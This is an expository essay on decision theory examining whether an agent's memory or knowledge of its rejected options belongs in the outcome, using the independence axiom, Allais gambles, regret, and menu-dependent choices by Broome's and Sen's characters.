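# Counting an Agent's Memory and Knowledge of a Choice as Part of the Outcome in Decision Theory

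## Lotteries, outcomes and the independence axiom

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person, should choose without knowing for certain what the choice will lead to. The orthodox answer is expected utility theory, in which the agent assigns each possible result a number for how much the agent wants it, multiplies that number by the result's probability, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave this rule an axiomatic basis by showing that an agent whose preferences meet a short list of consistency conditions chooses as though it followed the rule, whether or not it does the calculation.

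One of these conditions, the independence axiom, rests on the idea that a prize is the same whichever gamble it came from. But for many people, going home with nothing after turning down a certain fortune is a different experience from going home with nothing after losing a long shot, even though the bank balance is the same. If an agent's knowledge or memory of its options is part of the outcome, these are two different outcomes, and it becomes unclear what the axiom requires. Some decision theorists respond by describing outcomes in more detail, and others by giving up the axiom. A less familiar response is to ask what an agent would choose if it were going to forget the choice.

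### Outcomes, lotteries and menus

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. The theory starts from a finite set X of outcomes. A lottery over X is a probability distribution p that gives each outcome x a nonnegative probability p(x), with the probabilities summing to 1. If the outcomes are a car, some cash and a vacation, the lottery (0.7, 0.3, 0) gives a 70% chance of the car and a 30% chance of the cash. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1.

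The prize in a lottery can be another lottery. Suppose a machine plays lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. The overall chance of each outcome x is then αp(x) + (1 − α)r(x), so the mixture αp + (1 − α)r is itself a lottery over the same outcomes. In an example from Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), a 60% chance of playing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and a 40% chance of playing (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Mathematically, the two-stage game is the same lottery as a single draw with those final chances. Mongin, in *The Allais paradox* (2018), calls this the principle of compound lotteries and warns that agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as identical.

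The agent's preferences are a relation on lotteries. The notation p ≽ q means the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q means it strictly prefers p, and p ~ q means it is indifferent between them.

A menu is the set of options open to the agent when it chooses. The relation ≽ compares lotteries two at a time, without reference to the menu they came from. The agent has one ranking and chooses the highest-ranked option from any menu. So, as Fallenstein (2012) points out in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an agent who prefers A when only A and B are available cannot prefer B when C is also available. A preference that changed in this way would be menu-dependent.

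### The axioms and the theorem

Modern presentations usually list four axioms. For all lotteries p, q and r:

1. Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q and q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r. A good enough chance of p makes up for the risk of r, and a poor enough chance does not.
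4. Independence: for every α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.

All four axioms can be disputed. Completeness is an idealisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C will trade around the circle, pay a little for at least one of the swaps, and end up with what it started with, minus the money. Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, but the same people will cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

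The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects these conditions with the rule of expected utility. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a real number to each outcome, such that

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x),

where each sum runs over all the outcomes in X. Li has written out the theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step.

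The function u is unique up to scale and zero point. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does any function a·u + b with a > 0, and no others do. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, Bangkok must have utility 4. In both cases Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and only such ratios of utility differences are meaningful. The numbers don't measure absolute desirability and can't be used to compare one person's utility with another's. Fallenstein prefers to interpret them as describing which trade-offs between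 probabilities the agent will accept, which need not be the same as how good each outcome is.

### Why independence makes preferences linear in probability

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the value of a mixture of lotteries is the average of their values, weighted by the mixing probabilities. The independence axiom forces this linearity.

Let b be the best outcome and w the worst. Given continuity and independence, every outcome x has some chance u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a lottery that gives b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. In any lottery p, we can replace each prize x with its equivalent gamble on b and w. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement, because it swaps one component for an equally good one and leaves the rest of the lottery fixed. After the last replacement only b and w remain, and the total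 chance of b is Σ p(x)u(x). Independence also ensures that the agent prefers a higher chance of b, so the agent ranks lotteries by Σ p(x)u(x), which is their expected utility.

In expected utility theory, moving one percentage point of probability from outcome y to outcome x changes the value of a lottery by 0.01 × (u(x) − u(y)), regardless of how likely x already was. People often resist the implication that going from a 99% chance of x to certainty is worth exactly as much as going from 10% to 11%.

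Fishburn and Wakker, in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995), found that von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom. Their system mixed whole classes of equally good lotteries instead of individual lotteries. This only makes sense if replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally good one leaves the mixture equally good, which is a form of independence. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit versions of the axiom in 1950, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion about its absence from von Neumann and Morgenstern's system in 1952.

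The intuition behind the axiom is that what would happen in one case should not affect what the agent wants in another. Leonard Savage, the statistician who later extended the theory to agents who are not given probabilities, described a businessman who would want to buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, and also if the Democrat won. Surely he should buy without waiting for the result. The economist Paul Samuelson made the general argument. Suppose an agent prefers p to q and is now comparing αp + (1 − α)r with αq + (1 − α)r. If the event of probability 1 − α occurs, the agent gets r whichever it chose. The choice therefore matters only if the other event occurs, and then it is again a choice between p and q.

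Samuelson's reasoning relies on the branches of a lottery being mutually exclusive. Ordinary goods can complement each other because a person can own both. A left shoe, for example, is worth more to someone who has the right one. But an agent receives only one of a lottery's prizes, so it seems that one prize cannot raise or lower the value of another. The weak point is the assumption, in the phrase "gets r whichever it chose", that r is the same thing to the agent whether the alternative was p or q. The French economist Maurice Allais refused to accept this assumption when he argued with Samuelson at a conference in Paris in 1952.

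### The Allais gambles

Allais also produced the best-known case against the axiom. In the simplified version from Read the Sequences' *The Allais Paradox*, an agent chooses between 1A and 1B and, separately, between 2A and 2B.

| Gamble | $27,000 | $24,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | – | certain | – |
| 1B | 33/34 | – | 1/34 |
| 2A | – | 34% | 66% |
| 2B | 33% | – | 67% |

Many people choose 1A and 2B. In the first choice, they take the certain money to avoid a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower for a prize that is $3,000 larger.

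No utility function over money fits both choices. Preferring 1A to 1B requires

u($24,000) > (33/34)·u($27,000) + (1/34)·u($0).

Multiply both sides by 0.34, which turns 33/34 into 0.33 and 1/34 into 0.01, and then add 0.66·u($0) to each side:

0.66·u($0) + 0.34·u($24,000) > 0.67·u($0) + 0.33·u($27,000).

The left side is now the expected utility of 2A and the right side that of 2B. An expected utility maximiser who prefers 1A to 1B must therefore prefer 2A to 2B.

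The derivation used no fact about u, so supposing that the second $10,000 matters less than the first does not help. With u($0) set at 0, the agent's choices should depend only on the ratio of u($24,000) to u($27,000). The agent should take 1A and 2A if the ratio is above 33/34, or about 0.97, and 1B and 2B if it is below. An agent who maximised expected dollars would take 1B and 2B, since 24,000/27,000 is about 0.89.

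The algebra mirrors the independence axiom. Gamble 2A is a 34% chance of playing 1A and otherwise nothing, and 2B is a 34% chance of playing 1B and otherwise nothing. If p is 1A, q is 1B, r is "nothing" and α is 0.34, the axiom requires that an agent prefer 2A to 2B exactly when it prefers 1A to 1B.

Allais's own figures had a slightly different structure. His subjects chose between 100 million francs for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then chose between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. The options in each choice share an 89% chance of the same result, which is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Economists call this a common consequence effect. The dollar version is a common ratio effect because it scales both chances of winning down by the same factor,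 0.34. Both effects conflict with independence in the same way.

How many people have these preferences is unsettled. In a well-known variant by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, with prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 shekels, 82% of participants took the certain prize in one problem, 83% took the riskier gamble in the other, and 61% did both. Mongin considers the 61% figure less representative than those from other early experiments, which mostly fell between 27% and 42%. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reviews 14,909 observations from 39 articles and finds that the frequency of the common ratio pattern depends systematically on how the experimenters set up the choice.

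A more basic worry is that the pattern may be partly noise. For an expected utility maximiser, the gap between 2A and 2B is only 0.34 times the gap between 1A and 1B, so random slips of a given size will reverse the second choice more often than the first. A group of such people could therefore give many 1A-and-2B answers even if none of them preferred that pair. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by having 900 participants put values on gambles, and found no systematic preference of the common ratio kind. In a later reply, *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues applied a method that makes weaker assumptions about noise to new experimental data, and concluded that noise cannot explain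 either effect. In another reply, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) devised a stricter test for paired choices that stays unbiased across the standard models of random choice, and still found the common ratio effect highly prevalent in existing data. On balance, many people do seem to have the preference, though the raw percentages probably overstate how many.

For the theory of rational choice, how many people choose 1A and 2B matters less than whether a rational person could. Allais offered the gambles as an argument about what a rational person may prefer, and according to Mongin, those who later used them as an empirical refutation lost sight of this. If even one person can study the algebra, still prefer 1A and 2B, and be making no mistake, then either rationality does not require independence or the algebra misdescribes the options that person faced.

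### What the theorem takes for granted

The suspicion of misdescription comes from an easily missed assumption. The theorem takes the set X as given. Its axioms constrain how an agent ranks lotteries over X, but they do not determine what X contains or when two results count as the same outcome. The contradiction in the Allais case depends on u($0) having the same value in both inequalities, and therefore on winning nothing after choosing 1B being the same outcome as winning nothing after choosing 2B. The two are the same in money, but they may differ in other things the agent cares about.

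Fallenstein remarks that accounts of decision theory tend to leave "outcome" mostly undefined, and proposes that an outcome should contain all the information about the world, past, present and future, that matters to the agent's ultimate values, and nothing else. The agent must then be indifferent between any two actions that give the same probabilities over outcomes. If it is not, the description of the outcomes has omitted something that matters to those values.

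The theorem's other assumption is that the agent has preferences over every lottery on X, including mixtures of mixtures and lotteries that nobody could offer. This is harmless when the outcomes are sums of money, since any sum can be a prize at any odds, but it can become strange with richer outcomes. Savage's theory makes a similar demand, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with an act that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. The agent must rank this act even though nobody could perform it. An outcome such as "nothing, after turning down a certain $24,000" raises the same difficulty, because the theorem requires the agent to rank lotteries that have this outcome as a prize even when no certain $24,000 was ever offered.

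Outcomes of this kind also arise outside gambling. Fallenstein describes a manager, Alice, who has just decided to give Bob the same bonus as last year. An e-mail then arrives asking whether she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love it and would be ideal, but Alice cannot spare him, so she does not put his name forward. She then decides to pay him a larger bonus because she could have recommended him and did not, and she would want to do so even if nobody else ever learned of the e-mail. If the outcomes specify only who works where and for how much, Alice has the same two before and after the e-mail, Bob on his present contract with either the old bonus or a larger one, but her ranking of them has reversed. Her preference is then menu-dependent, which the theory does not allow. If the outcomes also include whether Alice knew of another option and passed it up, the pair she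 ranks after the e-mail differs from the pair she ranked before, so her ranking has not reversed. We therefore have to decide whether an agent's knowledge of its own options belongs in the outcome before we can say whether Alice, or a person who picks 1A and 2B, has broken the independence axiom or any other.

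## How awareness of the options can block independence

If an agent's knowledge of its options is part of the outcome, the independence axiom can fail to apply for three reasons, which often occur together but have different causes. First, placing a prize inside a gamble can change what the agent knows, which makes the prize a different one. Second, the theorem can require the agent to rank lotteries that could never take place. Third, the agent's ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available, so that it has no single ranking for the axioms to constrain.

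If outcomes are described coarsely, by their material results alone, the independence axiom plainly applies to the Allais gambles, and many people violate it. A finer description that also covers what the agent knew, remembered or could have had may remove these violations, but it makes it much harder to find a choice to which the axiom applies.

### Prizes that change inside a gamble

Goldschmidt, in *Foundations for Knowledge-Based Decision Theories*, discusses an example from Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry. A woman would read a certain book if she knew that author A wrote it, and also if she knew that author B wrote it. If she knows only that one of them wrote it, she may prefer to watch television, because part of her pleasure in a book comes from connecting it with the author's other works, and she cannot do that without knowing who the author is.

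Suppose television is worth 1 to her, reading a book by a known author is worth 2, and reading it without knowing the author is worth 0. She then prefers reading A's book to television if she knows A wrote it, and likewise for B's. If these were the prizes in the gamble she faces, independence would require her to prefer an even chance of the two to television. But the actual prizes are A's book and B's book read without knowing the author, each worth 0. Someone who concludes that she should read the book reasons like Savage's businessman, who would buy the property whichever party won the election. His conclusion is sound because he gets the same property whether or not he knows the winner when he signs.

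As Goldschmidt points out, standard decision theory handles the book example correctly if the possible states of the world include whether the reader knows who the author is. Reading is better than television in the states where she knows and worse in the states where she does not, so the argument from "either way I would read it" does not apply. Goldschmidt is examining a different kind of theory, in which rational preference depends directly on what the agent knows. In that kind of theory, the example is a counterexample to the corresponding axiom. One response he considers is to restrict such theories to decisions whose outcomes do not depend on the agent's knowledge.

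Let A and B be two prizes when the agent gets them for sure, and let A* and B* be the same material prizes when they come from a gamble. The independence axiom links a preference for A over B to preferences between gambles that contain A and B. If the actual gambles contain A* and B* instead, someone can prefer A to B and also prefer the gamble with B* to the gamble with A* without violating the axiom.

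### What knowing early is worth

A 2013 online debate about the independence axiom began with the example of a person who would rather have a trip to Ecuador than a new laptop, and a laptop than a trip to Iceland. Independence seems to require this person to prefer an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop to an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland, since they prefer the laptop to Iceland. But the gamble between Ecuador and Iceland guarantees a trip, so the person can ask for time off, buy a backpack and start on the paperwork before learning the destination. In the gamble between Ecuador and the laptop, those preparations have an even chance of being wasted.

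A defender of the axiom replied that the example treats different prizes as the same. A trip with advance preparation differs from a trip without it, and a laptop differs from a laptop plus a useless backpack, so the three prizes are really six. Some made-up utilities show how this resolves the conflict.

| Prize | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 7 | 10 |
| Laptop | 6 | 4 |
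| Iceland | 2 | 5 |

Someone who knows which prize is coming will prepare for a trip but not for a laptop. The sure prizes are therefore worth 10 for Ecuador, 6 for the laptop and 5 for Iceland, which matches the critic's ranking. In the gamble between Ecuador and the laptop, the best plan is to prepare, which has an expected utility of (10 + 4)/2 = 7. In the gamble between Ecuador and Iceland, preparing gives (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5, so an expected utility maximiser will choose the gamble between the two trips. This choice is consistent with independence, because Iceland is worth 5 to someone who prepares and the laptop only 4, so replacing the laptop with Iceland improves the gamble.

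The need to prepare can produce the Allais pattern even in someone who cares only about money. In another example from the debate, a trip around the world is worth $2,000 to someone who must first spend $100 on paperwork, and driving lessons, which need no paperwork, are worth $1,850. If both are certain, the person chooses the trip, which is worth $1,900 after costs. If each instead has a 50% chance, and the person must do the paperwork before learning the result, the chance of the trip is worth $1,000 − $100 = $900, while the chance of the lessons is worth $925. Halving both chances has reversed the choice, as in the common ratio effect. If the person could learn the result before doing the paperwork, the chance of the trip would be worth half of $1,900, or $950, and the choice would not reverse.

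Here knowledge is valuable only because it lets the agent act differently while waiting for the result. It loses that value if the result comes at once or if there is nothing to do in the meantime. It therefore poorly explains the preference for a certain $24,000 in the Allais case, where the wait may last a few seconds. A person who takes the sure money because of what they would know must usually care about the knowledge itself. For such a person, losing a gamble is worse when they know they could have had $24,000 for certain.

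The two kinds of value affect the theorem very differently. "A laptop and a useless backpack" is an ordinary prize. Anyone can buy a backpack and then receive a laptop, and a lottery can offer the combination at any odds. Describing prizes this finely takes some effort, and the list can grow very long when there are many possible preparations, but the axiom applies as before. "A laptop, knowing that it could have been Iceland" is harder to offer as a prize because it includes a fact about the gamble itself, that Iceland was another possible outcome.

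The critic pressed this point in a rejoinder, arguing that if an outcome includes everything that happens, it includes the agent's awareness of the choice it made. A laptop chosen over Iceland is then a different outcome from a laptop won in a gamble that was chosen over another gamble. The axiom starts from a preference between one pair of outcomes, but the gambles always contain a different pair. We could then infer nothing about a choice between gambles from any real choice between prizes, and the axiom would rule nothing out.

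The defender accepted that outcomes are never exactly the same, but compared the axiom to geometry. No line in the world is perfectly straight, yet geometry is useful because the edge of a desk is close enough. In most decisions, the memory of the rejected option matters little compared with what the agent gets, so treating the outcomes as equal does little harm. (Supposing that the agent forgets the choice would also make them equal.) The critic asked how to tell when the approximation is good enough. For a single decision, the test is whether the agent's feelings about its options change their expected utilities by more than the gap between them. In the Allais case the gap is small, and we can calculate how strong the feelings would have to be to exceed it.

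### The Allais gambles with a cost for regret

Let $0 have utility 0, $24,000 utility 1 and $27,000 utility 1.05. Suppose also that an agent who refuses a certain $24,000 and then wins nothing suffers a regret cost r, so this outcome has utility −r. An agent who wins nothing without having refused a sure prize has the ordinary $0, with utility 0. The expected utility of 1B is then

(33/34) × 1.05 + (1/34) × (−r) = (34.65 − r)/34.

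| Gamble | Expected utility without regret | Expected utility with regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: $24,000 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 1B: 33/34 chance of $27,000 | about 1.019 | (34.65 − r)/34 |
| 2A: 34% chance of $24,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2B: 33% chance of $27,000 | 0.3465 | 0.3465 |

Without regret, the agent chooses 1B and 2B. With regret, it prefers 1A to 1B when 1 > (34.65 − r)/34, that is, when r > 0.65. It still prefers 2B to 2A, because neither of those gambles involves refusing a sure prize. An agent with r above 0.65 therefore maximises expected utility both times by choosing 1A and 2B, a pair that no utility function over money can produce.

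A regret penalty of 0.65 is large, since it equals about two thirds of the utility of winning $24,000. It must be this large because the agent expects to incur it only once in 34 plays. The threshold also depends heavily on how much the extra $3,000 matters. If $27,000 has utility k, the agent chooses 1A when r > 33k − 34, and 2B when k is above 34/33, or about 1.03. For k = 1.04, the penalty need only exceed 0.32. For an agent who values money in proportion to its amount, k is 1.125, and the penalty would have to exceed 3.125, more than three times the utility of the sure prize. Regret can easily account for these choices if the agent values the two prizes almost equally, but it is a strained explanation if the agent badly wants the extra money.

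The calculation also depends on what the loser of 2B finds out. Suppose an urn holds 33 yellow balls, 1 red ball and 66 green ones. Gamble 2A pays on yellow or red, and 2B only on yellow. A player who chose 2B and sees the red ball knows that 2A would have won. If this causes the same regret, r, as losing 1B, the expected utility of 2B drops to 0.3465 − 0.01r, and the player prefers 2B to 2A only if r is below 0.65. But the player prefers 1A to 1B only if r is above 0.65, so no value of r gives both choices. Regret therefore explains both choices only if the loser of 2B feels less of it than the loser of 1B, either because the loser of 2B never sees the ball or because missing a 34% chance hurts less than giving up a certainty.

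### Lotteries that could never occur

Splitting $0 into an ordinary and a regretted version restores consistency in the two choices the agent actually faces. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers every lottery over the outcomes, which now include the regretted $0.

Some of the new lotteries are possible. The independence axiom uses a mixture of 1B and the ordinary $0, which gives a 33% chance of $27,000, a 1% chance of the regretted $0 and a 66% chance of the ordinary $0. A game show could arrange this in two stages. The player has a 66% chance of going home at once, and otherwise chooses 1B over 1A. Independence requires an agent who prefers 1A to 1B to plan on taking 1A if it reaches the second stage. It does not require the agent to prefer 2A to 2B, because a player who loses the single-stage 2B never refused a sure prize.

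Other lotteries are impossible to arrange. Suppose r is 1, so that the regretted $0 is as far below the ordinary $0 in utility as $24,000 is above it. In the theorem, this means that the agent is indifferent between the ordinary $0 for certain and a coin toss between $24,000 and the regretted $0. But the agent cannot be offered that choice. If the menu contains only a certain $0 and the coin toss, an agent who loses the toss has not refused a certain $24,000, and so ends up with the ordinary $0. If a certain $24,000 is added to the menu, an agent who takes the certain $0 has refused the $24,000, so that $0 is no longer the ordinary one.

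The number r was supposed to measure how much the agent dislikes a certain kind of loss. The theorem would give r a meaning through choices like this one, but this choice cannot exist. We can still infer from a preference for 1A that r is above 0.65 if we already assume that the agent maximises expected utility. But the theorem was meant to justify that assumption from the agent's preferences.

The problem is older than the debate about regret. In Savage's theory, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and preferences are over acts. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage also needed an assumption he did not list among his postulates, that for every consequence there is a constant act, which has that consequence in every state. Savage's own example raises a problem for this assumption. A man making an omelette has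 five good eggs already broken into a bowl and does not know whether the sixth egg is rotten. One possible consequence is a good six-egg omelette, so there must be an act that gives him one even if the sixth egg is rotten.

Describing consequences more finely makes this worse. Savage imagined a woman who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet before a picnic, without knowing whether it will be near water or near a tennis court. Owning a bathing suit cannot serve as a consequence, because its value depends on where the picnic is. Savage proposed using experiences instead, such as a refreshing swim with friends. As Gaifman and Liu observe, the constant act must then provide the swim even when she is sitting on a hot beach with a new racquet. Savage's finer description, like our splitting of the $0, was meant to make the value of each consequence independent of its surroundings.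 But including more of the surroundings in a consequence leaves fewer circumstances in which it could occur.

The demand that preferences cover every assignment of consequences to states is called the rectangular field assumption, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats it as a crucial and problematic step in Savage's theory. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, shows how many impossible acts the assumption allows. Suppose an agent can own a firm or not own it, and each action leads to either $100 or $0. A full description of a state specifies what each action would lead to, so there are four states. There are sixteen ways to assign $100 or $0 to these states, but only four are coherent. The other twelve give the agent $100 in the state where neither action pays, give $0 in the state where both do, or make both errors. Every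 constant act is incoherent. Aumann made a similar complaint in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of an act that brings sunshine if it rains and rain if it does not.

Schipper considers three solutions and finds each unsatisfactory. Leaving out the troublesome states means assuming, without evidence, that the agent gives them no weight. Keeping only the coherent acts leaves too few choices to reveal what the agent believes. The agent could instead rank incoherent acts anyway, as people sometimes sign contracts that contradict themselves, but then it is unclear what such a choice means.

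Gaifman and Liu, however, show that in problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences, two constant acts are enough, provided the agent prefers one to the other. The better one gets utility 1 and the worse one utility 0. Any act ranked between them is as good as some gamble that yields the better one if a certain event happens and the worse one otherwise, and the probability of that event is the act's utility. The theory therefore doesn't need an act that yields a six-egg omelette in every state. This helps with omelettes, but I doubt that it helps with the regretted $0. The construction still combines parts of different acts into new acts, and by definition a new act keeps the consequences of its parts. If one part comes from 1B, the new act contains the regretted $0 even if no one offered the agent a sure prize.

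This difficulty seems more serious for refused offers than for ordinary outcomes. Goldschmidt meets it with the outcome "running with no knee pain", which the theory makes available even in states where the agent's knees hurt, and regards it as probably a side effect of an idealisation that decision theory makes everywhere. That seems fair for knees and omelettes, because we can say how much we would enjoy a painless run without explaining how it came about. But refusing an offer that nobody made is a contradiction. The nearest possible outcome is a false memory of having refused, and an agent could mind a real missed fortune much more than an imaginary one.

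The philosopher John Broome put the problem in terms of practical and non-practical preferences, that is, preferences between things an agent could choose between and preferences between things it could not. Broome's character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. This looks like a violation of transitivity. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly if the alternative is mountaineering and not if the alternative is Rome. With two kinds of staying at home, the order is consistent:

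home, having passed up Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, having passed up mountaineering.

Transitivity now requires Maurice to prefer staying home, having passed up Rome, over going mountaineering. Nobody can offer him this choice, because if he stays home when he could go mountaineering, he has passed up mountaineering. The axiom still constrains his preferences, but only where no choice could reveal whether he satisfies it.

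Broome aimed the example at what *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) calls moderate Humeanism, the view that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. He argued that if moderate Humeans let Maurice divide his outcomes however he likes, they must accept that "rationality does not constrain practical preferences" at all. He proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

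The philosopher James Dreier thought we could put the impossible choice to Maurice as a thought experiment. If he would rather stay home, having passed up Rome, than go mountaineering, his story about cowardice is sincere and his preferences are rational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test can give the wrong answer. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice because a trip to Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She has no special feelings about staying at home and likes mountaineering better, so she fails the test, although her choices make as much sense as his. Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she would rather stay home, having passed up Rome, than go mountaineering, because she would be relieved not to be homesick. She passes, but her answer has nothing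 to do with the feature of Rome that explains her choices. Mamou concludes that a preference about an impossible choice can sometimes be evidence that an agent is rational, but cannot by itself make the agent rational. That seems right, and it is a problem for the theorem, because the proof uses such preferences as premises.

### When the ranking depends on the menu

For Maurice, the value of staying at home depended on what else he could have done. In some of the earlier examples, the other options made no difference. The reader who does not know who wrote her book gets less from it whatever else she could be doing. Likewise, someone might be devastated to lose a gamble with a 33/34 chance of winning, whether the alternative was $24,000 or nothing at all. Such a person can still have a single ranking of gambles described in terms of money, although that ranking is not linear in the probabilities.

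With the regret cost r, even this is impossible. If the alternative to 1B is a certain $24,000, losing the gamble carries the full regret cost, and 1B's expected utility is below 1 when r is above 0.65. If the alternative is a certain $1, an agent who loses has little to regret, and 1B's expected utility is about 1.019. The same gamble over money has two expected utilities, so its place in the ranking depends on which other options are available.

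Let ≽_M be the agent's ranking of the options in menu M. The agent then has one relation for the menu containing only p and q, and another for the menu containing only αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r, where r is again a lottery. Independence assumes that both rankings are parts of the same relation. If they are not, even a complete and transitive ranking within every menu would not connect the agent's choice in one menu with its choice in another.

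The best-known examples outside gambling come from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, but she would have taken that apple if there had been a second one. Adding an apple to the basket thus reverses her choice between the first apple and nothing. In another of Sen's examples, which Mamou recounts, a guest's choices form a cycle. He chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. He takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when the choice is between the two apples, he politely takes the small one.

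Baccelli and Mongin (2021) describe such cases as counterexamples to the "binariness" of preferences, the idea that comparing options two at a time is enough to determine what to choose from any menu. The usual defence is again to describe the outcomes more finely. The first guest then has a consistent ranking, with taking an apple that leaves one for the others first, taking nothing second, and taking the last apple third.

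A menu can also affect people's choices by giving them information about the options. In 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a customer who orders chicken when a restaurant offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs. An obvious explanation is that a restaurant serving frogs' legs probably cooks steak well. The customer uses the menu to judge the steak and does not care about the menu for its own sake. Decision theory can easily account for this because steak from a good kitchen and steak from a bad one are different prizes, a lottery can offer either at any odds, and the menu only changes their probabilities.

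We need to know something about the customer's reasons to see that this case differs from the guest's. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether any set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. This also applies to independence, because we can test the axiom only once we know which outcomes the agent regards as the same.

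An agent's reasons also determine whether the theorem can be applied once outcomes are described more finely. Suppose the dinner guest leaves the last apple because she wants the others to have some fruit. She then cares about how many apples remain, which a lottery can determine. The host could hand her an apple and toss a coin to decide whether to bring out more. Her outcomes can appear as prizes in any combination, and the axiom applies to her without difficulty. Suppose instead that she does not mind who gets the last apple and only wants to avoid being the person who took it. If a coin toss puts it on her plate, she has not taken it. Her own choice is part of the outcome she wants to avoid, so no lottery can offer that outcome as a prize at arbitrary odds. The same is true of Alice, the manager who raised Bob's bonus after the e-mail, because she cares that she knew of an opportunity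 for him and passed it up.

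## The view that everything the agent cares about belongs in the outcome

The polite dinner guest, the manager who raises Bob's bonus and the person who takes the certain $24,000 look inconsistent only if we describe their options by fruit, pay and money. Each has a reason that this description leaves out. The basic argument for fine description is a strong one. If a decision theorist omits something an agent cares about and then finds the agent's choices contradictory, the theorist has misdescribed the agent.

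Savage intended his theory for fully described problems. The states of the world, in a phrase that Mamou quotes, "must leave no relevant aspect undescribed". *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) states the matching ideal for outcomes, which should capture everything that ultimately matters. Savage's axioms do not require this, since they allow as few as two outcomes. A theorist could use only "rich" and "poor" for a woman who also cares about her health. If she then leaves a well-paid job that is making her ill, she seems to prefer being poor, although she has never turned down money before. We would add health to the outcomes rather than call her irrational, and regret and politeness seem to belong there just as much.

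A theorist who wants to keep such things out of the outcome has to say what people may care about. *Why you must maximize expected utility* warns that this can go wrong. For example, someone could reasonably object to an AI system that had planned their whole life in advance, or one that made its plans by simulating conscious people. A theory would rule out these objections if it assumed that nobody in their right mind cares how an AI plans, as long as the plans work. Fallenstein's first answer to the case of Alice and the bonus is therefore that Alice can care about anything she likes.

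### The emptiness objection

If describing outcomes in more detail can remove any contradiction, the axioms forbid nothing. Fallenstein asks whether decision theory still constrains what Alice does if her options can include "a larger bonus only if I could have recommended him", and how it can help her decide if it doesn't. Broome had earlier made the same complaint about transitivity, and Mamou calls it the emptiness problem.

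It takes one line to prove that the worry is justified. Let (x, M) be the outcome of getting x from menu M, and define

u(x, M) = 1 if the agent chooses x from M, and 0 otherwise.

If every outcome is labelled with its menu, any set of choices can be described as maximizing utility. Maurice's choices among staying home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle. There are eight possible ways to choose from each pair of these options, and two of them are cycles. Transitivity excludes both cycles when there are only three outcomes. Labelling each outcome with its menu produces six, and transitivity then excludes nothing because no outcome appears in more than one choice. The same labelling makes the Allais choices consistent with the independence axiom, since the axiom never connects the two decisions if winning nothing in 1B always differs from winning nothing in 2B.

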